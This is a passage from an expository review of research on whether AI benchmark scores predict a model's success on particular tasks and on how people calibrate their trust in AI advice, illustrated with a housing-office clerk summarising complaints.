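A model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI publishes its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines 39 benchmarks. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks in the comparison, and the lowest correlation is 0.46. The median is high partly because the index is calculated from all of these benchmarks.

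Epoch AI warns that the age of the models strongly affects correlations between benchmark scores. One benchmark in the set has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would put the 2019 models below the 2025 ones. If five new models all beat five old ones on two different tests, and the order within each generation on one test is unrelated to the order on the other, the rank correlation over all ten models still averages 0.76. But an office choosing among the five new models could not use their order on the first test to predict their order on the second.

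Some pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common, and with only five models, a correlation of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about 12% of the time.

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis, which combines many scores into a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. One component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. A second component was much smaller and of borderline statistical significance. High scores on tasks in which a model operates software over several steps raised a model's value on this component, while high scores on tests of vision and advanced mathematics lowered it. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

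The second component offers a clue to why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI notes slight evidence for the contingent world in one company's model, which was unexceptional at advanced mathematics after the company focused on software tasks.

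The difference matters a great deal in practice to the clerk. In a deep world, a high general score would be a good sign for work on housing complaints even if no developer had thought about them, whereas in a contingent world it would be a good sign only for the kinds of work that developers had deliberately improved.

### Commonsense scores and eight other tasks

One way to find the limits of general scores is to test models on tasks that developers probably didn't have in mind. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, giving 23 models four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight less familiar tests that call for the same sort of unstated knowledge. Among the well-known benchmarks, WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday situation would continue, and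 Social IQA and Physical IQA cover social life and physical objects. One of the less familiar tests checks whether a model recognises an indirect request, such as a tenant writing that her children are sleeping in their coats.

The benchmark scores predicted results well on two of the eight tasks: False Beliefs, which requires keeping track of what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, which requires following physical changes through a series of events. On a sarcasm test, the correlations were positive for accuracy but less consistent on another metric. For implicature, where a speaker implies something without stating it, several correlations were negative, meaning that models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse.

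Someone who used the benchmarks to choose a model would often have chosen badly. Among the 23 models, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tests by six places on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference would be about 7.7 places. The top three models on a benchmark seldom included more than one of the top three on a test.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether commonsense scores help to predict the results of models from an unfamiliar family. They fitted a regression to five of the six model families and predicted the sixth, repeating this for each family. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average result, and a negative value means worse than that. Predicting accuracy on False Beliefs from a model's size and its scores on three other benchmarks gave an R² of −0.28, and adding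 the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For presupposition, which concerns what a sentence takes for granted, it reached only 0.24. On the sarcasm test and a test of speakers' emotions, R² stayed below zero whatever they added.

Researchers have published cleaned-up versions of all four commonsense benchmarks, but these predicted results on the other tasks no better than the originals did. The rewritten WinoGrande was a much worse predictor. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Subject labels were little help either, since benchmarks correlated less strongly overall with tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other areas.

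The study probably understates how well general scores can predict results on other tasks. Its test of speakers' emotions has only 31 questions, so the standard error of a model's accuracy is about nine percentage points when it gets half of them right. Noise that large can change the models' ranking and hide a real relationship. The largest of the eight tests has about 200 questions. The models are open ones from families such as OPT, Pythia and Llama 3, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Gevers and Daelemans also had each model rate the probability of the answer options, whereas most people read answers that a model has written. On the other hand, the models varied widely in size and strength, which should have raised the correlations, as Epoch AI's caveat implies. Small tests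 also can't easily explain the negative correlations for implicature, which remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### One model on many tasks

A user who has already chosen a model needs to know how its performance varies across tasks. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, measured this on 316 tasks drawn from 31 datasets in fields including medicine, finance, transport and social surveys. Each dataset is a table with one row per person or case. The researchers turned a row into text, left out one column, and had a language model estimate the probability that the missing column held a particular value. The predictions were "zero-shot", meaning the models saw no solved examples.

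Ren and colleagues got many tasks from the same table by leaving out different columns. If the housing office kept such a table, one task might be to predict whether a tenant will complain again within a year, and another whether the fault was in the plumbing.

They scored each task by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen tenant who complained again than to a randomly chosen tenant who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are far too high.

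On the 31 main tasks, one for each dataset, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a median AUC of 0.72. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 on some tasks but was no better than guessing on others. Surprisingly little of this variation followed the subject matter. Across the tasks made from different columns, the dataset explained only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's AUC, and the other 81% was between tasks on the same dataset. For a small Llama model, the dataset explained 13%. Many datasets had some tasks with an AUC below 0.5 and others with an AUC above 0.9. An office that had seen the model make one kind of prediction well from its tenant records would therefore have little reason to expect it to do as well on the next.

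Some columns are harder to predict than others. A tenant's other details may reveal whether she is over 65, but her next complaint may be mostly chance. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program, XGBoost, on labelled rows and used its AUC as a rough estimate of the best achievable. They then divided the language model's AUC by XGBoost's. On this relative measure, the dataset explained 53% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for the Llama model. The models seem better in some fields than in others, but the difference shows up clearly only after adjusting for each task's difficulty. A user deciding whether to rely on a prediction can't make that adjustment, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the model was weak or the question was hard.

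#### Signals that need no answer key

Ren and colleagues also looked for ways to tell, without labelled data, whether a model will do well on a new task. They tried eight signals of four kinds:

- the model's rating of its own skill, given a description of the task
- its confidence in its answers to individual rows, averaged over the dataset
- the spread of its answers or of its stated confidence from row to row
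- its average AUC at predicting the other columns of the same table

The spread of the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of AUC for all four models in Ren and colleagues' study. Across the 31 main tasks, it accounted for 60% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for the small Llama model. This is probably because a model often fails by giving nearly the same answer for every row. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4 (the maximum possible is 0.5), the average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 over all tasks.

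The three smaller models' ratings of their own skill did not correlate with their performance. GPT-4o's ratings had some predictive value, but less than the spread of its predictions. GPT-4o was the most capable of the four, so stronger models may judge themselves better, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Performance on the other columns was a poor guide for every model, as expected when tasks on the same dataset vary so much.

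Someone with unlabelled cases can easily check the spread of the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives nearly every tenant a 30% chance of complaining again, its predictions are probably not useful. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee success, and the study found clear exceptions. Ren and colleagues recommend the check for screening out unpromising tasks and say that important uses still need labelled data.

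A good AUC also isn't enough for applying a reliance threshold, because the probabilities may be wrong even when their order is right. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were off by 24 percentage points on a typical dataset, often because they were all too high or all too low. Estimates close to 0 or 1 tended to be right more often than those in the middle, but this pattern was strongest on tasks where the model was doing well. It is therefore least useful on the tasks where a user most needs a warning.

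The study has limits. It used public datasets, parts of which the models may have seen in training, and a single question format. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also deals with predictions in which two people with identical records can have different outcomes, whereas everything needed for the clerk's summaries is in the complaint.

### Ranking models and knowing a success rate

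The encouraging and discouraging results are compatible because they describe different kinds of variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain differences between models on the same task, while Ren and colleagues measured differences in the same model's performance across tasks.

The difficulty of a task matters only for predicting how high models will score on it, not which models will do better than others. Before extracting their two factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos subtracted each benchmark's average score, which removed differences in difficulty. Their figure of over 90% therefore covers which models do better than others, but not how high the scores are. Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect: when they adjusted for difficulty, the share explained by the dataset rose from 19% to 53%.

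The clerk needs to know the success rate on complaints, which depends on the task's difficulty as well as the model's ability. BenchPress estimates a benchmark's difficulty from other models' scores on it. In the example above, these scores supplied the average of 60% and the spread of 0.8. Every benchmark in the table had results for at least eight models, but a private task like the clerk's has none. The small errors Zeng and Papailiopoulos report therefore probably do not carry over to such a task. This is an inference from how the method works, since they tested it on public benchmarks.

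The office could fill in the missing column by testing several models on its own complaints, but it would then already have the success rates it was looking for. The method would become useful when a new model came out. With complaint results for about eight earlier models, the office could use the new model's public scores to estimate its success rate before testing it.

General scores are a more reliable guide when the office only has to choose between models. Even then, the results of Gevers and Daelemans are a reason for caution, especially when the work differs from anything on the public tests.

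### Abilities behind the scores

Some researchers have tried to improve predictions with factor analysis, which estimates the abilities (latent factors) that produce the scores. If a benchmark score reflects both ability and incidental factors, the ability should predict results on a new task better than the score does.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this idea to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ranking that Hardy and colleagues later analysed. He used their scores on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. His model treats each score as

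score = (loading₁ × ability₁) + (loading₂ × ability₂) + … + error

A loading is the weight of an ability in a particular set of questions. The error term accounts for the quirks of one test, such as an awkward answer format, so that they don't distort the estimates of ability. Kearns made two changes to the standard version. He adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and then stretched them much as BenchPress does, and he let each ability depend on the logarithm of the language model's parameter count.

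Size was worth including, because the average correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part that size could predict. In the standard version, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests had in common, and Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for size. In his version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. However, a version that stretched the scores but ignored size gave almost the same split, so the stretching seems to account for most of the difference.

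To test whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new set of questions, Kearns hid one set at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models to learn how scores on the hidden set depended on those abilities, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. This resembles using results from older models to predict how a better one will score.

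The mean squared error on the stretched scale was 1.156. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.561, so the other scores clearly helped. But an earlier method that uses principal components and has no error term gave 1.473, and the difference from Kearns's result was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The errors ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for puzzles about the timing of events.

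This method needs even more data from the new task than BenchPress does. Kearns had the scores of about 3,500 models on each "unseen" set of questions before he predicted the remaining scores. Better estimates of ability may improve predictions on public tests, but they do not show how hard a private task is.

### Measuring what a task demands

Evaluators can also judge a task's difficulty from the task itself. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each question demands of whoever answers it, then compare those demands with a profile of the model's abilities.

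Eighteen scales rate the demands of a question, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two record how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate number gives the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, such as 75% with four options.

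Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o use the written scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, because rating them by hand would be slow. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels those people agreed on.

The ratings showed that many benchmarks test more than their labels indicate. For example, one set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also rated as considerably demanding on most of the other scales. This may help explain why subject labels were such a poor guide in the study by Gevers and Daelemans.

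#### From demands to abilities

To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which the corresponding demand is at least as high as every other demand. They work out how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

In this formula, d is the level of demand, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. If k were 1, the model would answer 79% of questions at level 3 correctly and 33% at level 5.

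An ability measured in this way depends much less on the mix of questions than accuracy does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of these science questions right. If a tester copied the hardest ones 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so its measured ability would stay at 4.3. The measurement also uses only the model's own results, so adding other models to the comparison does not change it.

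Such a set of abilities allows simple explanations of a model's results. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4.

#### Predictions for single questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 language models. Each program takes the 19 numbers for a question and estimates the probability that its model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with two alternatives that use the question's wording. One was a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to make these predictions, and the other used averaged word features.

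They also made the test harder in stages, first predicting results on questions from tasks new to the program, then on questions from whole benchmarks new to it. The table gives the AUC for telling the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The figures in brackets are the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

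| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |
| Averaged word features | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |

The demand ratings were better than the fine-tuned language model at separating right answers from wrong ones on new benchmarks, but not on familiar tasks. The word features did slightly worse than guessing on the new benchmarks. Predicting with a model's average accuracy, the figure on a leaderboard, would give an AUC of exactly 0.5 in both settings, the same as guessing, because every question would get the same probability.

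The 3.7-point gap on new benchmarks is remarkable because the program had seen no model's results on them. But it is an average, so the error on any single benchmark could be larger. The gap also varied by model. For GPT-4o the gap was 5.8 points and the AUC was 0.83, while for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the gap was 1.5 points and the AUC was only 0.71.

The method might give the clerk two estimates that a general score does not. It could estimate how often the model would summarise complaints correctly before anyone had marked a summary. It could also give a higher probability of a correct summary for a short complaint than for a long and tangled one, which would help her decide which summaries to forward.

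The evidence doesn't yet reach that far. The strongest model in the study, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and there were few questions at level 5 to show where it would fail. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models released since then would need harder questions. Even the new benchmarks in their test were published ones with answers that a program could grade. Few of the 16,108 questions made high demands on verbal expression, the ability to put ideas into words, so a program trained on the full set has little data for predicting how well a model will write a clear and complete paragraph.

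## What do people do with a published score or a few good answers?

The clerk has probably read a published score and seen the model handle a few complaints well. She has to decide from that which work to give it, without a statistical program to predict which summaries will be right. In experiments, people respond to both kinds of evidence. It is harder to establish whether they respond by the right amount, partly because that depends on how closely the evidence resembles the task.

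### Stated and observed accuracy

Most experiments on stated accuracy have used classifiers built for a single task. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people in the United States predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater would want to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it.

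Some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier cases. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases. The four models made identical predictions for the forty dates, so all participants saw the same advice. After twenty dates, each participant learned how often they and the model had been right so far, and the model's accuracy was 80% for everyone.

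The stated accuracy affected how often participants switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted the model. The effect shrank but did not disappear after they saw the model's 80% accuracy. Paying participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

The lingering effect may be sound reasoning rather than a bias, because 20 cases are weak evidence next to 500. If the 20 cases were a fair sample of the earlier ones, someone who had read "90%" and then saw 16 right out of 20 should combine the two into 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. Someone who had read "60%" should arrive at 60.8%. The 20 cases deserve much more weight if the earlier ones were of a different kind, as they usually are for someone reading a benchmark score.

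A large enough gap between the record and the stated accuracy is a sign that the cases differ. In a second experiment, the model was right on 55% of the dates before the feedback for some participants and on 100% for others. The stated accuracy had at most a very small effect after the poor record, but still had a significant effect after the perfect one. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 tries, so participants who saw the poor record had good reason to set such a figure aside. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right only about four times in 100,000, so those who saw the perfect record had just as good a reason to ignore a figure that low. Participants may have been more willing to disregard a stated accuracy above the record than one below it.

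In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues also saw signs that people compare the model's record with their own and trust it more if it has done better, unless its record falls well short of its stated accuracy. A person who is right 60% of the time would gain by following a model that is right 75% of the time, but might not follow it if its developer had advertised 95%. A high published score could therefore cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

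### Does knowing the accuracy improve decisions?

People can respond to a score without making better decisions. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reported that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance helps people, or which people it helps.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 people and transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person, and only one is telling the truth. GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The researchers assembled sets of five transcripts on which GPT-4 had been right once, twice or three times, so as an adviser it was 20%, 40% or 60% accurate.

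Each participant judged one set alone, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to any of them. About half also learned how many of the five guesses were right, but not which ones. A correct final answer on a randomly chosen transcript earned three dollars. The table shows the share of all transcripts on which people switched to a guess that differed from their own, and the accuracy of their final answers. The figures in brackets are the change in accuracy from their first answers, in percentage points.

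| AI's accuracy | Switched, not informed | Switched, informed | Final accuracy, not informed | Final accuracy, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% (−5) | 25% (+0.4) |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% (−2) | 44% (+2) |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% (+10) | 46% (+10) |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to its answer about equally often whether its accuracy was high or low. On average, they expected it to be right 60% of the time. Learning that its accuracy was lower than that made them switch less often, while learning that it was exactly 60% changed little.

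The evidence that the information made their answers more accurate is weaker. With the worst adviser, Bhattacharya and colleagues report a significant loss of five points among the uninformed and no loss among the informed. But the uninformed group had started higher, at about 31% compared with 25%, before either group had heard of the AI, and the two groups finished almost level, at 26% and 25%. (The researchers treat the starting points as statistically equivalent.) With the 40% adviser, the informed group finished significantly higher than the uninformed group, by six points, although it had started about two points ahead.

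Even informed participants relied on the AI too much when it was bad and too little when it was good. If its guess has a 20% chance of being right, the other two contestants share the remaining 80%, so picking one of them at random would be right 40% of the time. Nobody should have switched to the AI's guess in that case, but people did on 14% of the transcripts. Accepting every guess from the best adviser would have given participants 60% accuracy, but the informed group reached 46%.

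Their overconfidence probably explains much of that shortfall. People who worked with the best adviser were on average about 60% confident in their own first guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. They knew exactly how good the AI was but thought they were just as good. The clerk's gain and loss also depend on what would happen without the model, so even a perfectly accurate score for the model won't calibrate her reliance if she misjudges her own summaries.

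Leaderboard readers have far less relevant information than the participants in either experiment had. The speed-dating model's stated accuracy was measured on speed dates. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, but in the experiment it answered one fixed question with three options, and the disclosed accuracy was its result on the same five transcripts that participants were judging.

### Overselling and underselling the same model

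Published ratings of a general-purpose model usually come with its name, release date and a good deal of publicity. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied a model's description independently of the model itself. They assigned 162 people to six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

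Before using the model, each participant saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and ratings from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity ratings came from the named model's rank on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. For another third, it described a stronger model from the same family, so their model was oversold, and for the rest, it described a weaker one.

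Everyone then rated the model before and after working with it on three tasks: reproducing a picture with an image generator, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initial letters.

The page affected first impressions. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, people gave an oversold model 5.46 before using it and an undersold model 4.79. After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but a gap remained. A rating of the model's usefulness and ease of use followed the same pattern, with a smaller gap at the start.

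Moving up one tier in the real model raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Changing the model's description from undersold to matched, or from matched to oversold, raised quality by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.28). But the margin of error for the description's effect runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

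People's impressions of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations. An increase of one standard deviation in expectations met was associated with impressions that were 0.47 and 0.50 standard deviations higher on the two rating scales. The corresponding figures for the quality of the work were −0.01 and 0.11, neither significant. People who came away more confident in their own ability to work with the model also thought better of it.

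The link with expectations is partly unsurprising, since a model that exceeds expectations has almost by definition improved the user's opinion of it. No link with quality appeared, but the measure of quality was noisy enough that it could have hidden a real one. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, about the same as the human raters' correlation with one another. For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

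Morabito and colleagues measured impressions, and none of their tasks required people to accept or reject a wrong answer. Their closest measure of reliance compared what people submitted with what the model had written. On the task with the initials, submissions from the oversold group were about twice as close to the model's wording as those from the undersold group (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical). Everyone did that task last of the three, so the difference may have come from the task being open-ended or from the time people had already spent with the model.

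The housing office should be careful with staff surveys for the same reason. If it introduced one model as the market leader and another as a cheap alternative, staff ratings would partly reflect those descriptions. Leaderboards built from users' ratings are open to the same distortion. Hiding the models' names should reduce it, unless users recognise a model from its writing style.

### When people choose the questions

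Besides reading scores and descriptions, people try a model out and decide from a few answers what else to use it for.

A benchmark takes its questions as given. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the share of question x in the test. The model's accuracy is then

Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, replace p(x) with h(x|f), the human deployment distribution. This is the share of question x among the questions that people choose to give model f. The model's performance in use is

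Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

A more capable model gets more questions right, which raises t. But people who have seen what it can do may give it different questions, which changes h.

This second effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose a strong model correctly answers every question that a weak model does, and some others. On any fixed test, the strong model will score at least as high. But if people asked the strong model only a question it gets wrong, and the weak model only a question it gets right, the strong model would be right 0% of the time and the weak model 100%. This can happen with any such pair of models, as long as the strong one is not perfect and the weak one gets something right.

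Nobody would choose questions this way, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. Vafa and colleagues give a more natural example. Both models can do all arithmetic. The weak model can do nothing else, while the strong one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tries the weak model correctly concludes that it is good only for arithmetic, but one who tries the strong model concludes that it can do mathematics in general and gives it every kind of mathematical problem.

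With ten questions of each kind, the weak model gets ten questions and answers all of them correctly. The strong model gets thirty and answers twenty correctly, a success rate of 67%. If the user gains B from a right answer and loses C from a wrong one, the weak model brings 10B and the strong one 20B − 10C. The user is worse off with the strong model only if C is greater than B, which means a reliance threshold above 50%. At the clerk's values of B = 1 and C = 9, the weak model brings a gain of 10 and the strong one a loss of 70.

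### What people infer from one answer

How often users make mistakes like this depends on how they generalise. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that takes people from the observed answer to the new estimate.

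Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, should not affect beliefs about its arithmetic. To avoid filling the survey with such pairs, the researchers ran it in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, an older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage.

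People's inferences were fairly predictable. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 when predicting only from whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers affected beliefs more than right ones, with BERT putting the average probability of a change at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the pairs in the survey were chosen to be informative. A right answer to an easy question about colours did little to raise people's confidence in a model's chemistry, but a wrong answer lowered it.

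This way of judging ability works well for people but less reliably for language models. A person who fails an easy question probably can't answer a hard one, and someone who can work out an economic formula can usually do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, answered a question about consumption and saving correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which footballer ended up in which position in one puzzle but failed at another worded almost identically.

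Vafa and colleagues checked this explanation with chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents saw answers from people and from language models without knowing which were which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. The comparison used 585 judgements and the answers of 15 people, so it is suggestive at best.

### Are stronger models riskier when mistakes are costly?

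The boldest claim in the study is that more capable models can do worse in use when mistakes are expensive. To test it, Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs matched what each model got right. For each question,

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the probability people gave to its being right. The weight on wrong answers, α, corresponds to C/B, so each value of α implies a reliance threshold of α/(1 + α). The researchers divided the average by its highest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1. Five of the eight models scored as follows.

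| Reliance threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. This is probably because a strong model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for later questions, including those it will get wrong.

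The evidence for the reversal is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. GPT-4 still leads at 90%, the clerk's threshold. At 99%, the best and worst of the eight models are only 0.013 apart, and that estimate comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and has no error range. On a second measure, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 is still the best model at 95% and comes last only at 99%.

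The beliefs in the formula are also estimates, because nobody in the survey saw these eight models' answers to the 500 pairs and said what they expected next. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the researchers used averages for the size of the change.

The score also has problems at a high threshold. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and dividing by the maximum removes most of the effect of how many there are. The score therefore comes close to the average doubt people attach to wrong answers, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. If people doubted each wrong answer equally, a model that fails on 10 questions in 100 would score about the same as one that fails on 50, although the second would do about five times as much harm. The formula also uses b itself rather than the decision that follows from it. A user with a 99% threshold who thought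 an answer 62% likely to be right would not act on it.

The models are from 2024 or earlier, and models from late 2026 would get most of the survey's questions right. People have also had more practice with language models since then, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change with experience. The distinction between p(x) and h(x|f) should outlast the numbers. If the clerk sees good summaries of short complaints and starts forwarding the long ones as well, her results will get worse even though the model hasn't changed.

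### Carrying expectations from one task to another

The survey showed people a single answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied.

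In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then learned the correct answer and the AI's. They then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People's expectations carried over from one job to the next. Those who ended one job with an estimate of the AI's accuracy that was ten points higher began the next with an estimate about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis. Once the researchers accounted for people's estimates at the end of the previous job, the AI's actual accuracy on that job did not help predict their starting estimates on the next.

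Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task, but that standard is too strict. As the benchmark correlations showed, a model that is strong in one field tends to be strong in others, so someone who doesn't know how good an assistant is can reasonably infer something about its travel planning from how well it handles grammar. But the same model's results also vary widely between tasks, so carrying over the full adjustment would be wrong too. Carrying over three or four points in ten might be about right for some models and some pairs of tasks. It was misleading in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the accuracy of each task separately.

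Within each job, people revised their estimates about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a person starts out thinking the AI has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. If the AI's first answer is wrong, their estimate should fall to (0.7 × 4 + 0)/5, or 56%. Moving half as far would leave them at 63%.

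Participants' own forecasts indicated how firmly they held their beliefs. Before each job, they said what they would think if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. They then changed their minds less than those forecasts implied. Fewer than half of the rounds passed the strictest checks on the forecasts, but looser checks gave nearly the same result.

Expectations also differed before anyone had seen the AI do anything. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. People who scored higher on knowledge of AI were also more optimistic.

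A ten-point rise in people's estimate of the AI increased the odds that they would let it answer by about 17% to 20%, enough to move someone from handing over half of the rounds to about 54%. People who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to let the AI answer. Biswas and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether success on one job led people to hand over more of the next, but a rough estimate can be made from their two results. An extra ten points of belief at the end of one job adds three points at the start of the next, which would raise the share handed over by only about one percentage point. Even a difference of sixty points, the gap between the AI's accuracy on pictures and on grammar, would raise it from 50% to about 58%.

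The carry-over from one task to another is therefore modest. Slow learning may matter more, because people learned slowly even when they saw the correct answer after every round. If the clerk forwards a summary unchecked, she learns of a mistake only if the repairs team complains, and she may never get confirmation that the summary was right.

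## When does testing on the task itself put reliance right?

The clerk can find out how often a model is right on her work by marking its answers on a sample of it. Signals that need no answer key can help her decide whether a model is worth testing, but she needs marked cases to measure its success rate. A badly designed test can mislead her as much as a leaderboard can, and even a good one won't help unless it changes what she does.

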